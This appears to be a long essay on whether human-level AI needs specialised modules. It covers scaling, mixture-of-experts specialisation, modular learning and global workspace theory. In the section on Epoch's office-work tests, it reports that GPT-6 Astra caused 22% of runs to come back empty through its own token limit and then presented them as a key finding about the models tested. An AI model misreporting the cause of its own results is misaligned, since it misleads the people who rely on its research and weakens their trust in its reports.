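Models remain poor at learning on the job. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a July test in which models repeatedly played a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, and there was little evidence that they improved with practice. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, but those gains came from developers releasing new models. A person would improve at either game just by playing it for an evening.

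### Parameters and synapses

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which one nerve cell influences another. People often compare this number with a model's parameter count, because each weight in a neural network also gives the strength of a connection. GPT-3 had less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and Kimi K2 has about a hundredth. If models reach human level when the two counts match, that would take a model about a hundred times the size of Kimi K2.

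A model with 100 trillion parameters would be fairly easy to store, since at one byte per parameter it would fit in the memory of eight of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Training it would be much harder, because at 20 tokens per parameter it would need 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly seven times the estimated stock of public human-written text. Training would also take 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. Completing that in 90 days on H100 chips would draw about 540 gigawatts, more than the average electricity consumption of the United States.

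If the same model is a mixture of experts and, like Kimi K2, uses 3.2% of its parameters for each token, the training computation at 20 tokens per parameter in use falls to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, only twelve times 10^26. The comparison therefore puts human level either out of reach or a few years away, depending only on whether idle parameters count. That question can't be answered from the number of synapses.

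A deeper problem is that synapses and parameters function differently. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, while a synapse's strength can change over anything from milliseconds to years, so one synapse may be worth several parameters. Sutskever mentions the related possibility that neurons compute more than we think. But a transformer applies the same parameters at every position in its input, while the brain needs separate connections for each part of the visual field, even where they do the same job, so one parameter may be worth many synapses. A good share of the brain's wiring also handles functions that a language model doesn't need, such as balance.

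Brains also have far more connections relative to their experience than models do. Someone who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience, or one second for every 40,000 synapses. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. A brain may need an enormous number of connections to learn from one short life, so a model that can learn from the whole internet may not need as many.

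Gwern quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as joking that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2 to the power of 42. A target of 100 trillion, based on the brain's synapses, is not much better founded. Existing models are better evidence. The leading companies' models do research-level mathematics, and memory and cost make it very unlikely that they have anywhere near 100 trillion parameters. Models can therefore reach human level in some abilities with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, but no size anyone has tried has been enough for learning from a few evenings of play.

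### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases the case for general methods on the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as though the amount of computation available will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a slightly longer time than a typical project lasts, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better. Sutton also thinks, in a passage quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, that the contents of minds, such as ideas of space, objects or other agents, are too complicated to write down, so designers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover them.

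This argument is strong against a system whose designer separates a module for space from a module for other people's beliefs. It is much weaker against a workspace, which is a narrow shared channel that contains no knowledge about the world. The channel is a rule for how the parts of a system exchange information, much like attention, which people designed into transformers. If training decides what the modules do and what enters the channel, a system of competing modules could count as one of Sutton's general methods. It would still have to keep improving as computation grows, as transformers have.

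Salatiello draws the opposite conclusion from the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Since every method favours some kinds of solution, Salatiello argues, designers should build problem-specific modules instead of one universal architecture. The theorem allows for modules but doesn't require them, because its average includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern at all. The problems that people care about come from one world and share a lot of structure, so a single preference for simple explanations could serve for nearly all of them.

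Robotics has become a test of Sutton's lesson. RoboDojo scores how well an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 64.9%, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2, a general model, also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes an Anthropic employee's prediction that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". Some specialised systems are still ahead, but general models are clearly gaining on them.

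Marcus's favourite counterexample is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. It shows that a specialised system can be superb at one job, but not that a general intelligence needs to consist of such systems, because a general model can use AlphaFold as a tool, as a biologist does. Greg Brockman's case for a single model, also in R&D World, is partly about money. OpenAI pulled back from its video generator Sora, which ran on a separate line of technology, because maintaining two lines is very hard when computing capacity is short. That is a good reason for a company to prefer one model, but it is little evidence of how minds work.

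Sutton no longer sides with the people who quote him most. R&D World prints a message in which he praised Marcus for arguing the limitations of language models "well, again and again". This needn't contradict the essay, because one can see learning from what people have written as another way of building in human knowledge, on a scale that Sutton didn't have in mind.

### Theorems and office work

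The most impressive evidence for the scaling view comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the startup had the proof by the third day.

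Nobody can now claim that these models only repeat what they have read. In mathematics at least, the premise that they can reach human-level ability is true, and they have already surpassed that level. But mathematics suits them unusually well. A program can check a proof, so a system can try thousands of routes, discard the failures and learn from the successes. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that a mentor can teach a young researcher without any such automatic score.

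Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its ordinary research work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by the standard they apply to human employees, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The highest-scoring models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automating the work, since the models may have earned most of their marks on the easier parts.

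In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about the models under test, although its own limit had caused them. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are faults of judgement more than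 of knowledge. Competing modules might keep a system from settling for its first idea, but better training might do this just as well.

The trend gives sceptics less support than the verdict does. The best average rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, so the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. I expect this list of weaknesses to look different in a year.

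### How much of the progress comes from size

Size is a poor explanation for several of the largest recent jumps. GPT-5.2 tripled its predecessor's score on ARC-AGI-2, yet its pretraining loss was barely below that of GPT-4. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's index in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. The newer model costs a fifth less per token and runs up to 30% faster, which would be surprising if Anthropic had made it much larger. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the company's cheaper model, beats the older GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. These examples all support the same conclusion but don't prove it, because prices depend on more than size.

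Reinforcement learning now makes up much of the training. Sutskever had heard by late 2025 that companies were using more computation for it than for pretraining. It uses so much because a model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it gets a single score, so it learns little from each attempt.

But reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, because it can only strengthen successes that occur. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries. In 1,000 attempts it has less than a 10% chance of succeeding even once, so there is usually nothing to strengthen. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in 100, at least one success is almost certain. Brockman describes the same effect at OpenAI, where a stronger pretrained model makes fewer mistakes and learns faster in every later stage. It makes little sense to credit, say, 30% of the progress to size and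 70% to reinforcement learning, because their effects multiply.

Models can achieve even more when they work in teams of agents. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder. If all the subagents had run throughout, they would have done about 22 years of continuous work. None of this came from adding parameters during those eight days, though a much weaker model would probably have failed with any number of copies.

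## Specialised modules: what counts as one and what it gains

Researchers use "module" for anything from a few neurons to a whole language model in a team of agents. This broad usage tempts people to credit all modules with advantages that only some have. In the debate over human-like intelligence, a module is a part of a system that does a specialised job and exchanges little information with the other parts. Both conditions come from older work on complex systems and the mind.

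### From Simon's rooms to a formula

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the elements inside each part affect one another strongly but the parts affect one another weakly. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each containing cubicles with thin partitions. If heat starts out unevenly spread, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next hour, you only need to know about its own room, but over a week you also need the other rooms' average temperatures. So the parts are separate only to a degree, which depends on the timescale.

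The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter condition in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983): a module must be encapsulated, meaning that it can't draw on what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, so whatever part of the mind judges their length has no access to the measurement. Fodor thought perception and the decoding of speech worked like this but general reasoning did not, because almost any fact can turn out to matter to any conclusion. A tide table, for example, may settle a murder case. This is a problem for anyone who cites Fodor in favour of building AGI from modules, since general reasoning is the ability most in question. Global workspace theory offers a way round it, because broadcast would let encapsulated modules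 share their results.

Salatiello gives a version for machine learning:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*r*(*x*))

The routing function *r* determines which modules run on the input *x*, and the aggregation function *g* combines their outputs, most simply as a weighted sum. Any network satisfies this formula if the whole network counts as a single module, so the formula alone can't identify which networks are modular. Salatiello's accompanying description adds the restrictions: modules have dense connections inside and sparse ones outside, they specialise, and they can do their jobs largely on their own. Two experiments could test the last two properties. A part is specialised if removing it destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact, and it is separate if it still does its job without the other parts.

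Modules also differ in origin. A person decides the job of a designed module, such as a calculator that a language model can call. With a trained module, a person draws the boundary and training determines its job. An emergent module forms inside a network without anyone drawing a boundary. Salatiello calls both designed and trained modules "architectural", but the bitter lesson is a much stronger argument against designed ones.

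### Layers, circuits, copies and LeCun's agent

Salatiello counts the layers of a network as modules, because each one processes only the output of the layer before. But a transformer's layers are better described as stages in a calculation, because they pass thousands of numbers to each other for every token, and neighbouring layers often do similar work.

Some parts of trained language models have a clear function. An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which helps a model continue a pattern it has seen only in its prompt. But induction heads read from and write to the same vectors as the rest of the network, so they are specialised but not very separate. They may also not be typical. Salatiello describes experiments by Csordás and colleagues, who searched trained networks for the subset of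 weights responsible for each subtask. They found such subsets, but the networks did not reuse them when the same rule appeared in a new combination. Specialisation is much less useful if a network has to learn the same function again for every context.

Copies of one model have the opposite problem, because they are separate but barely specialised. In a team where one copy plans, another writes code and a third criticises, the copies exchange only text, which is a narrow channel compared with the vectors inside a network. Salatiello lists such agents as modules. But their weights are identical, so they have the same abilities and blind spots, and any copy could take over the critic's job. Such a team can still be useful, as a second draft or check often is, but its success is little evidence of the value of combining different models.

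Yann LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous agent is a much clearer case. It has six parts: a perception module that estimates the state of the world, an actor that proposes actions, a world model that predicts their results, a cost module that scores those predictions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that prepares the other parts for the task. In familiar situations, the actor picks an action directly. In a new situation, it proposes a sequence of actions, then uses the world model's predictions and the cost module's scores to revise the sequence and lower its cost. The system then trains the actor on the solution so that it can respond without planning next time.

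These are designed modules, although LeCun wants training to adjust all of them together, which weakens the boundaries between them. The design divides them by type of operation rather than by subject, so it builds in less knowledge about the world than a module for chess or chemistry would. The modules also compete little, because the configurator directs the others and they don't have to share a channel. So evidence that modules help isn't necessarily evidence for a workspace.

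### One token's path through a mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is the hardest case, because many of the largest models use it and the name suggests a panel of specialists. The Chinese company DeepSeek sets out a complete design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, arranged in 61 layers. In a typical layer, a token goes through these steps:

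1. Attention mixes in information from other tokens and produces a vector of 7,168 numbers.
2. The router, a small set of learned weights, turns this vector into a score for each of the layer's 384 experts.
3. The model selects the six experts with the highest scores, after small corrections that keep the workload even.
4. Those six experts process the vector, and so does one shared expert that runs for every token. Each is a small network with about 66 million parameters.
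5. The layer adds up the outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores, and adds the sum to the token's vector.
6. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and its own experts.

The model has more than 23,000 routed experts, which hold nearly all of its parameters, and a token passes through 366 of them. Together with attention and the other shared parts, these make up 49 billion active parameters, about 3% of the total. Generating a token takes roughly 0.1 trillion operations, compared with 3.2 trillion for a network that used all its parameters. This reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert may be needed for the next token and all of them have to be ready in memory.

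In its first three layers, V4-Pro chooses experts with a fixed formula based on the token, instead of a learned router, so the same word goes to the same experts whether it appears in a poem or a contract. DeepSeek evidently doesn't need experts to divide the work by subject, at least in those layers.

A mixture of experts fits Salatiello's formula, with the router as *r* and the weighted sum as *g*. The experts compete, in a sense, for six places, but the router chooses them before they have produced anything, whereas a workspace would select among competing contents. Whether the experts count as modules depends on what they have learned to do.

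### Whether experts specialise by subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine fields and recorded which experts three models used for each. The lists of most-used experts for different fields overlapped by about 87% on average. In one layer of an older DeepSeek model, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. When the team suppressed a group like this in a single layer, the model's share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer.

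These experts clearly matter, but the study probably overstates how general they are. It did not suppress other experts for comparison, and losing most of a layer's routing weight would do damage whatever those experts did. The study also generally recorded routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way in every subject.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, investigated what leads the router to choose an expert. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's vectors into features with recognisable meanings, to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it had a single topic, and would spread over about 16.6 groups if assigned at random. The average was 11.3 groups for OpenAI's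 gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, a small open model. An expert therefore covers many loosely related topics, though fewer than chance would produce. The test is a little harsh, since an expert specialised in medicine might cover several of the 50 groups.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, developers train the router to spread tokens evenly so that every expert is used. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router then has to send each subject to many experts.

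*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts specialise on a finer scale. It describes experts with narrow tasks, from joining word fragments in early layers to enforcing correct formatting in late ones. One OLMoE expert responds to patent and legal citations.

These findings are easier to reconcile at the level of neurons, the individual units inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of six models by how much they contributed on different kinds of text, such as mathematics, medicine and code, and compared the top 6.25% for each kind. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Chance alone would give about 6%. Neurons important for only one kind of text were concentrated in some experts, but those experts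 also served other kinds. So language models do specialise by subject, but their specialisms don't match the division into experts.

Task format mattered too. Multiple-choice and free-answer texts with similar content shared only about 35% of their top neurons, another reason to be wary of conclusions from a single multiple-choice exam.

The most useful test is to remove experts and see what the model can still do. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models, each with 14 billion parameters (1 billion active), on the same trillion tokens. One had a standard design. When they kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, its score on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points. Its experts had specialised in types of word, such as prepositions or proper names, so every subject needed most of them.

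The other model, EMO, had one extra rule during training. For each document, the router averaged its scores over all the tokens to pick a pool of experts, and it could choose each token's experts only from that pool. EMO lost only about 1 point when it kept just a quarter of its experts, and 3 points when it kept an eighth. Its experts specialised in topics such as health or US politics, although nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

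Groups of experts in EMO are therefore modules in a fairly strong sense, while those in a standard mixture mostly aren't. But modularity did not make the whole model more capable. With all its experts available, EMO scored slightly below the standard model on four of five sets of tests, including 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems. Its advantage was that someone who needs only one subject can save memory by loading a fraction of the model.

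### Learning from fewer examples

Modules could contribute most to human-like intelligence by making learning faster, because larger models alone seem unlikely to match the speed of human learning. Suppose a result depends on six numbers, and a network needs to see ten values of each. If the numbers interact in arbitrary ways, the network has to cover a million combinations. If the result is the sum of six separate effects, six modules could each learn one effect from ten values, and about 60 examples might be enough.

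Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, turn this idea into a theorem. They consider problems of the form

*y*(*x*) = [*y*₁(*U*₁*x*) + … + *y*ₖ(*U*ₖ*x*)] / √*k*

where *x* can vary in *m* independent ways and each *U* picks out only a few of them for one module. For a unified network, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with *m*. For a modular network with the same structure as the problem, it doesn't grow with *m* at all.

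The theorem is less general than it sounds. The exponential growth comes from an assumption about how complicated the target becomes as *m* rises. The theorem also treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which leaves out much of how real networks learn which aspects of the input matter. A unified network might learn some of the structure itself, and it can at least represent the structure with relatively few units. Salatiello cites a proof by Poggio and colleagues about functions that combine eight inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. To approximate the smoothness-one case to within 0.1, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of 100 million units and a deep one needs about 700, ignoring constant factors. An ordinary deep network gets this benefit as long as its connections include the ones the function needs.

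In one experiment, Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to learn sums of sine waves, each running in a different direction through the input. A plain modular network's structure matched the problem, but it needed more examples than a unified network because the right directions were hard to find during training. The team added a step before training to search for directions that let each module fit the data with small weights. With that step, the modular network needed fewer examples than either the unified network or the plain modular one.

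In a harder version of the task, the unified network had an average error of 1.302, the plain modular network 0.555 and the modular network with the extra step 0.393. Both modular networks clearly beat the unified one, but the difference between them is only about as large as its standard error over five runs, so it could easily be due to chance. The team's method also did best at classifying several small pictures joined into one input, including combinations of objects that had not appeared together in training.

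All these tasks consist of separate parts whose results add up, and the researchers built the networks to match. Even then, the modular networks needed more examples as *m* grew, contrary to the theorem. The experiments show that modules can save a lot of data when a problem has the right structure, but finding that structure is a large part of the work.

### Recombining skills

A child who has seen white balls and red boxes can recognise a white box. A system with separate modules for colour and shape should be able to do this too, because the colour module has already learned to recognise white and the shape module has already learned to recognise boxes. Salatiello reports that modular networks generalise well to such new combinations when designers know how a task divides up and assign the modules accordingly. When the networks have to learn the division themselves, the advantage is inconsistent.

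The largest test of this is by Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*. They invented tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest, each example contains two numbers and a label saying which rule applies, and the rule determines how much each number counts towards the answer. They compared four designs:

- a unified network;
- a modular network that learned its own routing from the whole input;
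- a modular network whose routing depended only on the rule label;
- a modular network in which the researchers gave each rule its own module.

They trained about 20,000 models of different sizes and network types on different tasks. The networks with hand-assigned modules performed best most often, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Those that learned their own routing usually beat the unified networks, but often by a small margin. With few rules, the unified networks were sometimes better.

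The modules often failed to divide the work properly. One might never run while another handled two rules, a failure that researchers call collapse. Mittal and colleagues measured it as

collapse = 1 − *R* × *p*

where *R* is the number of rules and modules, and *p* is the share of the work that goes to the least-used module. Collapse is 0 if every module does its fair share and 1 if any module does nothing. It got worse as the number of rules increased. Basing the routing on the rule label alone helped only slightly, even though the label contained everything the router needed.

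Every model had unlimited fresh data, so the study could not show whether modules reduce the number of examples needed. But its evidence on whether ordinary training finds a good division of labour is hard to dismiss, especially since Bengio is a prominent supporter of workspace-like designs. Mittal and colleagues suggest forcing the router to spread the work evenly. That prevents collapse, but in language models it may also spread each subject over many experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min avoided this problem in EMO by balancing the work over many documents at once, which left the router free to use different experts for different documents.

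The brain's modules do not by themselves show that machines would benefit from having them, because the brain may have evolved them for more than one reason. Salatiello describes simulations of evolution in which networks became modular when their goals kept changing but the subgoals stayed the same. If the brain's modules evolved for this reason, machines facing a varied world would probably benefit from modules too. But in other simulations, networks became modular under a constant goal simply because connections were penalised, so the brain's modules may partly reflect its limited energy supply.

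### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

Training a network on a new task changes weights that its older skills depend on, and those skills can deteriorate badly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A modular system can prevent this by learning the new skill in a new module and freezing the old ones so that their weights don't change. Some systems add a module of fixed size for each task, and others add a bigger one when the task is less familiar.

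But the system grows with every task, and it has to identify each task to use the right module. Frozen modules also can't benefit from later learning. A doctor who studies statistics will read old trial results more critically, but a system that kept its medical knowledge frozen would not improve in this way.

Wang, Bhagia and Min ran a small test of a less rigid approach with EMO. They took out 32 of its 128 experts, trained them further separately and put them back. The full model improved, but not to the level the 32 experts had reached alone. Developers may therefore be able to update a model in parts, with some loss of quality.

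DeepSeek keeps skills separate only during training. After pretraining V4, it trained independent specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent, then trained one model to imitate them all. This replaced a method in which a single model practised everything together. DeepSeek apparently found separation useful for developing skills but unnecessary in the finished product. One company's choice is weak evidence, and a system that kept learning as people do would have no end of training at which to merge its specialists. The argument from forgetting is therefore strongest for the lasting memory that current models lack.

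### Why No Free Lunch does not favour modules

The No Free Lunch theorem, which Salatiello cites in support of modules, gives them no advantage. Suppose a system has to answer yes or no in three cases it has never seen. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight remain equally likely whatever the system has learned before, it will get 1.5 answers right on average. That average is the same for a modular system, the most advanced language model and a coin toss.

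A modular system would also get 1.5, because its router and modules together make up one learning method, and the theorem applies to that method as much as to a unified network.

The theorem supports the case for modules only if real problems come in types that need different methods, and a system can tell which type it is facing. The first assumption needs empirical evidence. The second poses another learning problem, because a router also has to generalise from old cases to new ones, and the routers that Mittal and colleagues tested often did this badly. Boopathy's theorem is a better basis for the case because it specifies the structure a problem must have before modules save any data. Nobody has yet measured how much of what people do has that structure.

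## How modules compete for a shared workspace

A system of specialised modules needs to decide which module's result matters most at the moment and send it to the others. A router can choose modules before they run, but learned routers often choose badly. Alternatively, the system can run many modules at once, use a number attached to each result to select a winner, and send the winning result to every module. Researchers developed this idea over about thirty years, partly while trying to build machines that could recognise patterns and speech.

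### Demons and blackboards

*Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) proposed a design for recognising patterns that nobody can fully describe in advance. Simple programs called demons work at four levels. Data demons hold the input, and computational demons work out its features. Each cognitive demon weighs those features as evidence for one possible answer and produces a "shriek", which is louder the better the evidence fits. A decision demon then picks the answer with the loudest shriek. In letter recognition, for example, two upright lines and a crossbar might make the H demon shriek loudly and the A demon more quietly.

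The demons work in parallel, partly because nearly independent parts are easier to modify than a machine in which everything affects everything else. Pandemonium has bids and selection but no broadcast. The loudest shriek becomes the answer, and the other demons never receive it, so they can't build on it.

Blackboard systems added a shared workspace. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes a 1976 program that recognised spoken sentences from a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It had about a dozen independent parts, such as one that proposed words from syllables and one that checked grammar. They communicated only by writing hypotheses on a shared database, the blackboard. An unclear recording might produce both "till" and "tell", and both "rings" and "brings", giving four competing phrases. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would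 be and ran the most promising one. In one test, the program had an error rate of 29% with this scheduling, compared with 48% when it ran every action in no particular order. Scheduling also took less than half the time.

A blackboard differs from a shared workspace in that it can hold any number of rival hypotheses. The modules of Hearsay-II competed for scarce processing time, not for space on the board.

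Competition also worked only where the ratings were reliable. When the program spotted words from sound alone, it found about 75% of the words the speaker had said, and the correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average among about 20 rivals. Letting hypotheses compete this early was harmful, so the team had the program finish its low-level processing before it began selecting among them.

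A rival program called HARPY did better on the same test. It combined its knowledge of speech in a single network, though not a neural one. HARPY misunderstood 5% of the sentences and Hearsay-II 9%, and HARPY used about a third as much computation. Erman and colleagues thought Hearsay-II did worse partly because it sometimes discarded the correct interpretation too early, had weaker rules for how words run together and had been tuned for less time. They also expected HARPY's design to struggle with more complex kinds of knowledge. This early result favoured the integrated design, but one narrow test from 1976 is limited evidence.

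Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, applied the idea to the whole mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) summarises his thesis as the claim that coping with a wide range of conditions takes many interacting specialists, not a single all-purpose program. Minsky called the specialists agents and thought each was mindless on its own. If an agent's own parts stay in conflict for too long, it loses ground to its competitors. For example, a child who can't decide what to build with blocks may give up and go to eat. The book describes many mechanisms for handling such conflicts, but no single channel that every agent shares.

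### The theatre

Baars's global workspace theory, published in 1988, centres on a small shared channel. Baars compared the mind to a theatre with a lit stage and a huge audience of unconscious processors in the dark. Whatever is on stage is conscious, and the whole audience receives it. The theory grew partly out of the blackboard work, and Raj Reddy, one of the researchers behind Hearsay-II, was among its influences. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) credits the workspace idea itself to the AI pioneer Allen Newell.

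*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) illustrates the cycle with an example. You meet someone at a party and can't remember her name. Many modules are working at once, on faces, voices and what to say next, and each submits its result with a bid. The question "What's her name?" gets a high bid because the situation is embarrassing, so it wins and every module receives it. One module responds with the memory that you met in a neuroscience class. That memory wins a later round and leads another module to recall that she is interested in consciousness. A wrong guess, that her name starts with S, also wins a round. An hour later, as you drive home, a module submits "Tina" with great certainty, and that wins.

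No part of the system needed a record of where the name was stored, because the broadcast reached every module, including the one that held it. This is the main advantage claimed for a workspace on unfamiliar problems, where nobody can predict which knowledge will be relevant.

### Ignition and limited capacity

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues developed Baars's theory into a theory about neurons. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe this theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which discusses evidence of a workspace inside a language model. In their account, the workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex. The network is densest towards the front of the cortex and in a few other high-level regions. It amplifies one piece of information, sustains it and shares it widely.

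Information enters the workspace through a process called ignition. About 250 milliseconds after someone sees or hears something strong enough to notice, activity suddenly spreads across much of the brain and persists. This activity also amplifies the response of the circuits that first detected the stimulus, so the process reinforces itself. A stimulus too weak to notice produces only local activity, which soon dies away.

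The best test of whether awareness grows gradually is to present the same stimulus many times, exactly at the threshold. The brain's responses fall into two groups, one strong and one weak, whereas gradual growth would produce mostly medium-strength responses.

Other experiments show limited capacity. People counting passes in a film of a ball game often miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. When two tasks follow each other closely, people process the second task hundreds of milliseconds late, a delay called the psychological refractory period.

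The gorilla and the delay are good evidence for a bottleneck but weaker evidence for broadcast, because something could have to wait or go unnoticed without the winner reaching every module. The case for broadcast rests more on the widespread activity of ignition, and that evidence is mixed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium used 256 volunteers to test the theory against a rival. The theory predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared from view, but the group mostly failed to find it.

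### The Conscious Turing Machine

Baars left the competition vague. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum gave it exact rules in a mathematical model called the Conscious Turing Machine. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2021) describes a stage that holds one "chunk" at a time. A chunk contains a short message, the address of the processor that sent it, the time, and a weight. The size of the weight is the bid, and its sign marks the message as good or bad news.

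The chunks compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. If two chunks bid *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*); otherwise the second wins. The winner enters the next round with the combined bid, *a* + *b*.

Suppose modules A, B, C and D bid 5, 3, 1 and 1. A competes with B, and C competes with D. Each winner carries its pair's combined bid into the final, 8 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the first pair's winner wins the final with probability 8/10.

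| Module | Bid | Chance in round 1 | Chance in the final | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5/8 | 8/10 | 50% |
| B | 3 | 3/8 | 8/10 | 30% |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 2/10 | 10% |
| D | 1 | 1/2 | 2/10 | 10% |

A's chance of winning is 5/8 × 8/10 = 5/10, because the 8s cancel. The same happens in a tournament of any size, so a module's chance is always its own bid divided by the sum of all bids, regardless of the pairings. If winners carried only their own bids, A would win 52% of the time in this draw and 56% if it met C first.

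A deterministic rule that always sends the larger number through would pick A every time, so the other three would never reach the stage while the bids stayed the same. With other bids, the highest bidder can even lose a deterministic tournament if each winner carries its pair's total into the next round. In one of the Blums' examples, the bids are 3, 3, 1 and 4. The first pair's winner enters the final with 6 and the module that bid 4 enters with 5, so a module that bid 3 wins.

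Blum and Blum defend the use of chance with a case in which two modules bid 1,024 and 1,025 and all the others bid 1. A deterministic rule would ignore one of the two leaders, while their rule is supposed to give each about half the time. But their machine has 2^24 processors, so the bids of 1 would add up to about 16.8 million, and the two leaders together would win only about once in 8,200 rounds. The rule gives the intended result only if nearly all the other processors bid zero.

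Each broadcast includes the sum of all bids, so a processor with an urgent message can bid that much and have a roughly even chance of winning. But several processors could do this at once, and then the system would learn little from the bids.

Each processor adjusts its bids as it learns, to keep them accurate. It multiplies its future bids by 3/2 if the broadcast was wrong and its own submission was right, and halves them if both were wrong. After the party, the module that guessed S would bid less and the one that found "Tina" would bid more. The rule is sensible when feedback arrives, but for many questions people think about, feedback comes late or never.

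### A workspace that can be trained

The Blums' model specifies the competition and leaves most of the modules' work open. Goyal and colleagues built a neural network in which training shapes both. Each module has a state vector, and the workspace is a small set of slots, each holding another vector. At every stage, the network first updates the slots:

*M* ← softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

*M* is the content of the slots. The network computes the queries *Q* from what the slots already hold, and the keys *K* and values *V* from the modules' states; *d* is the length of a key. Multiplying *Q* by *K* scores how well each module's state matches each slot. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, so a larger weight for one module leaves less for the others. Then every module reads the slots and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to its own state.

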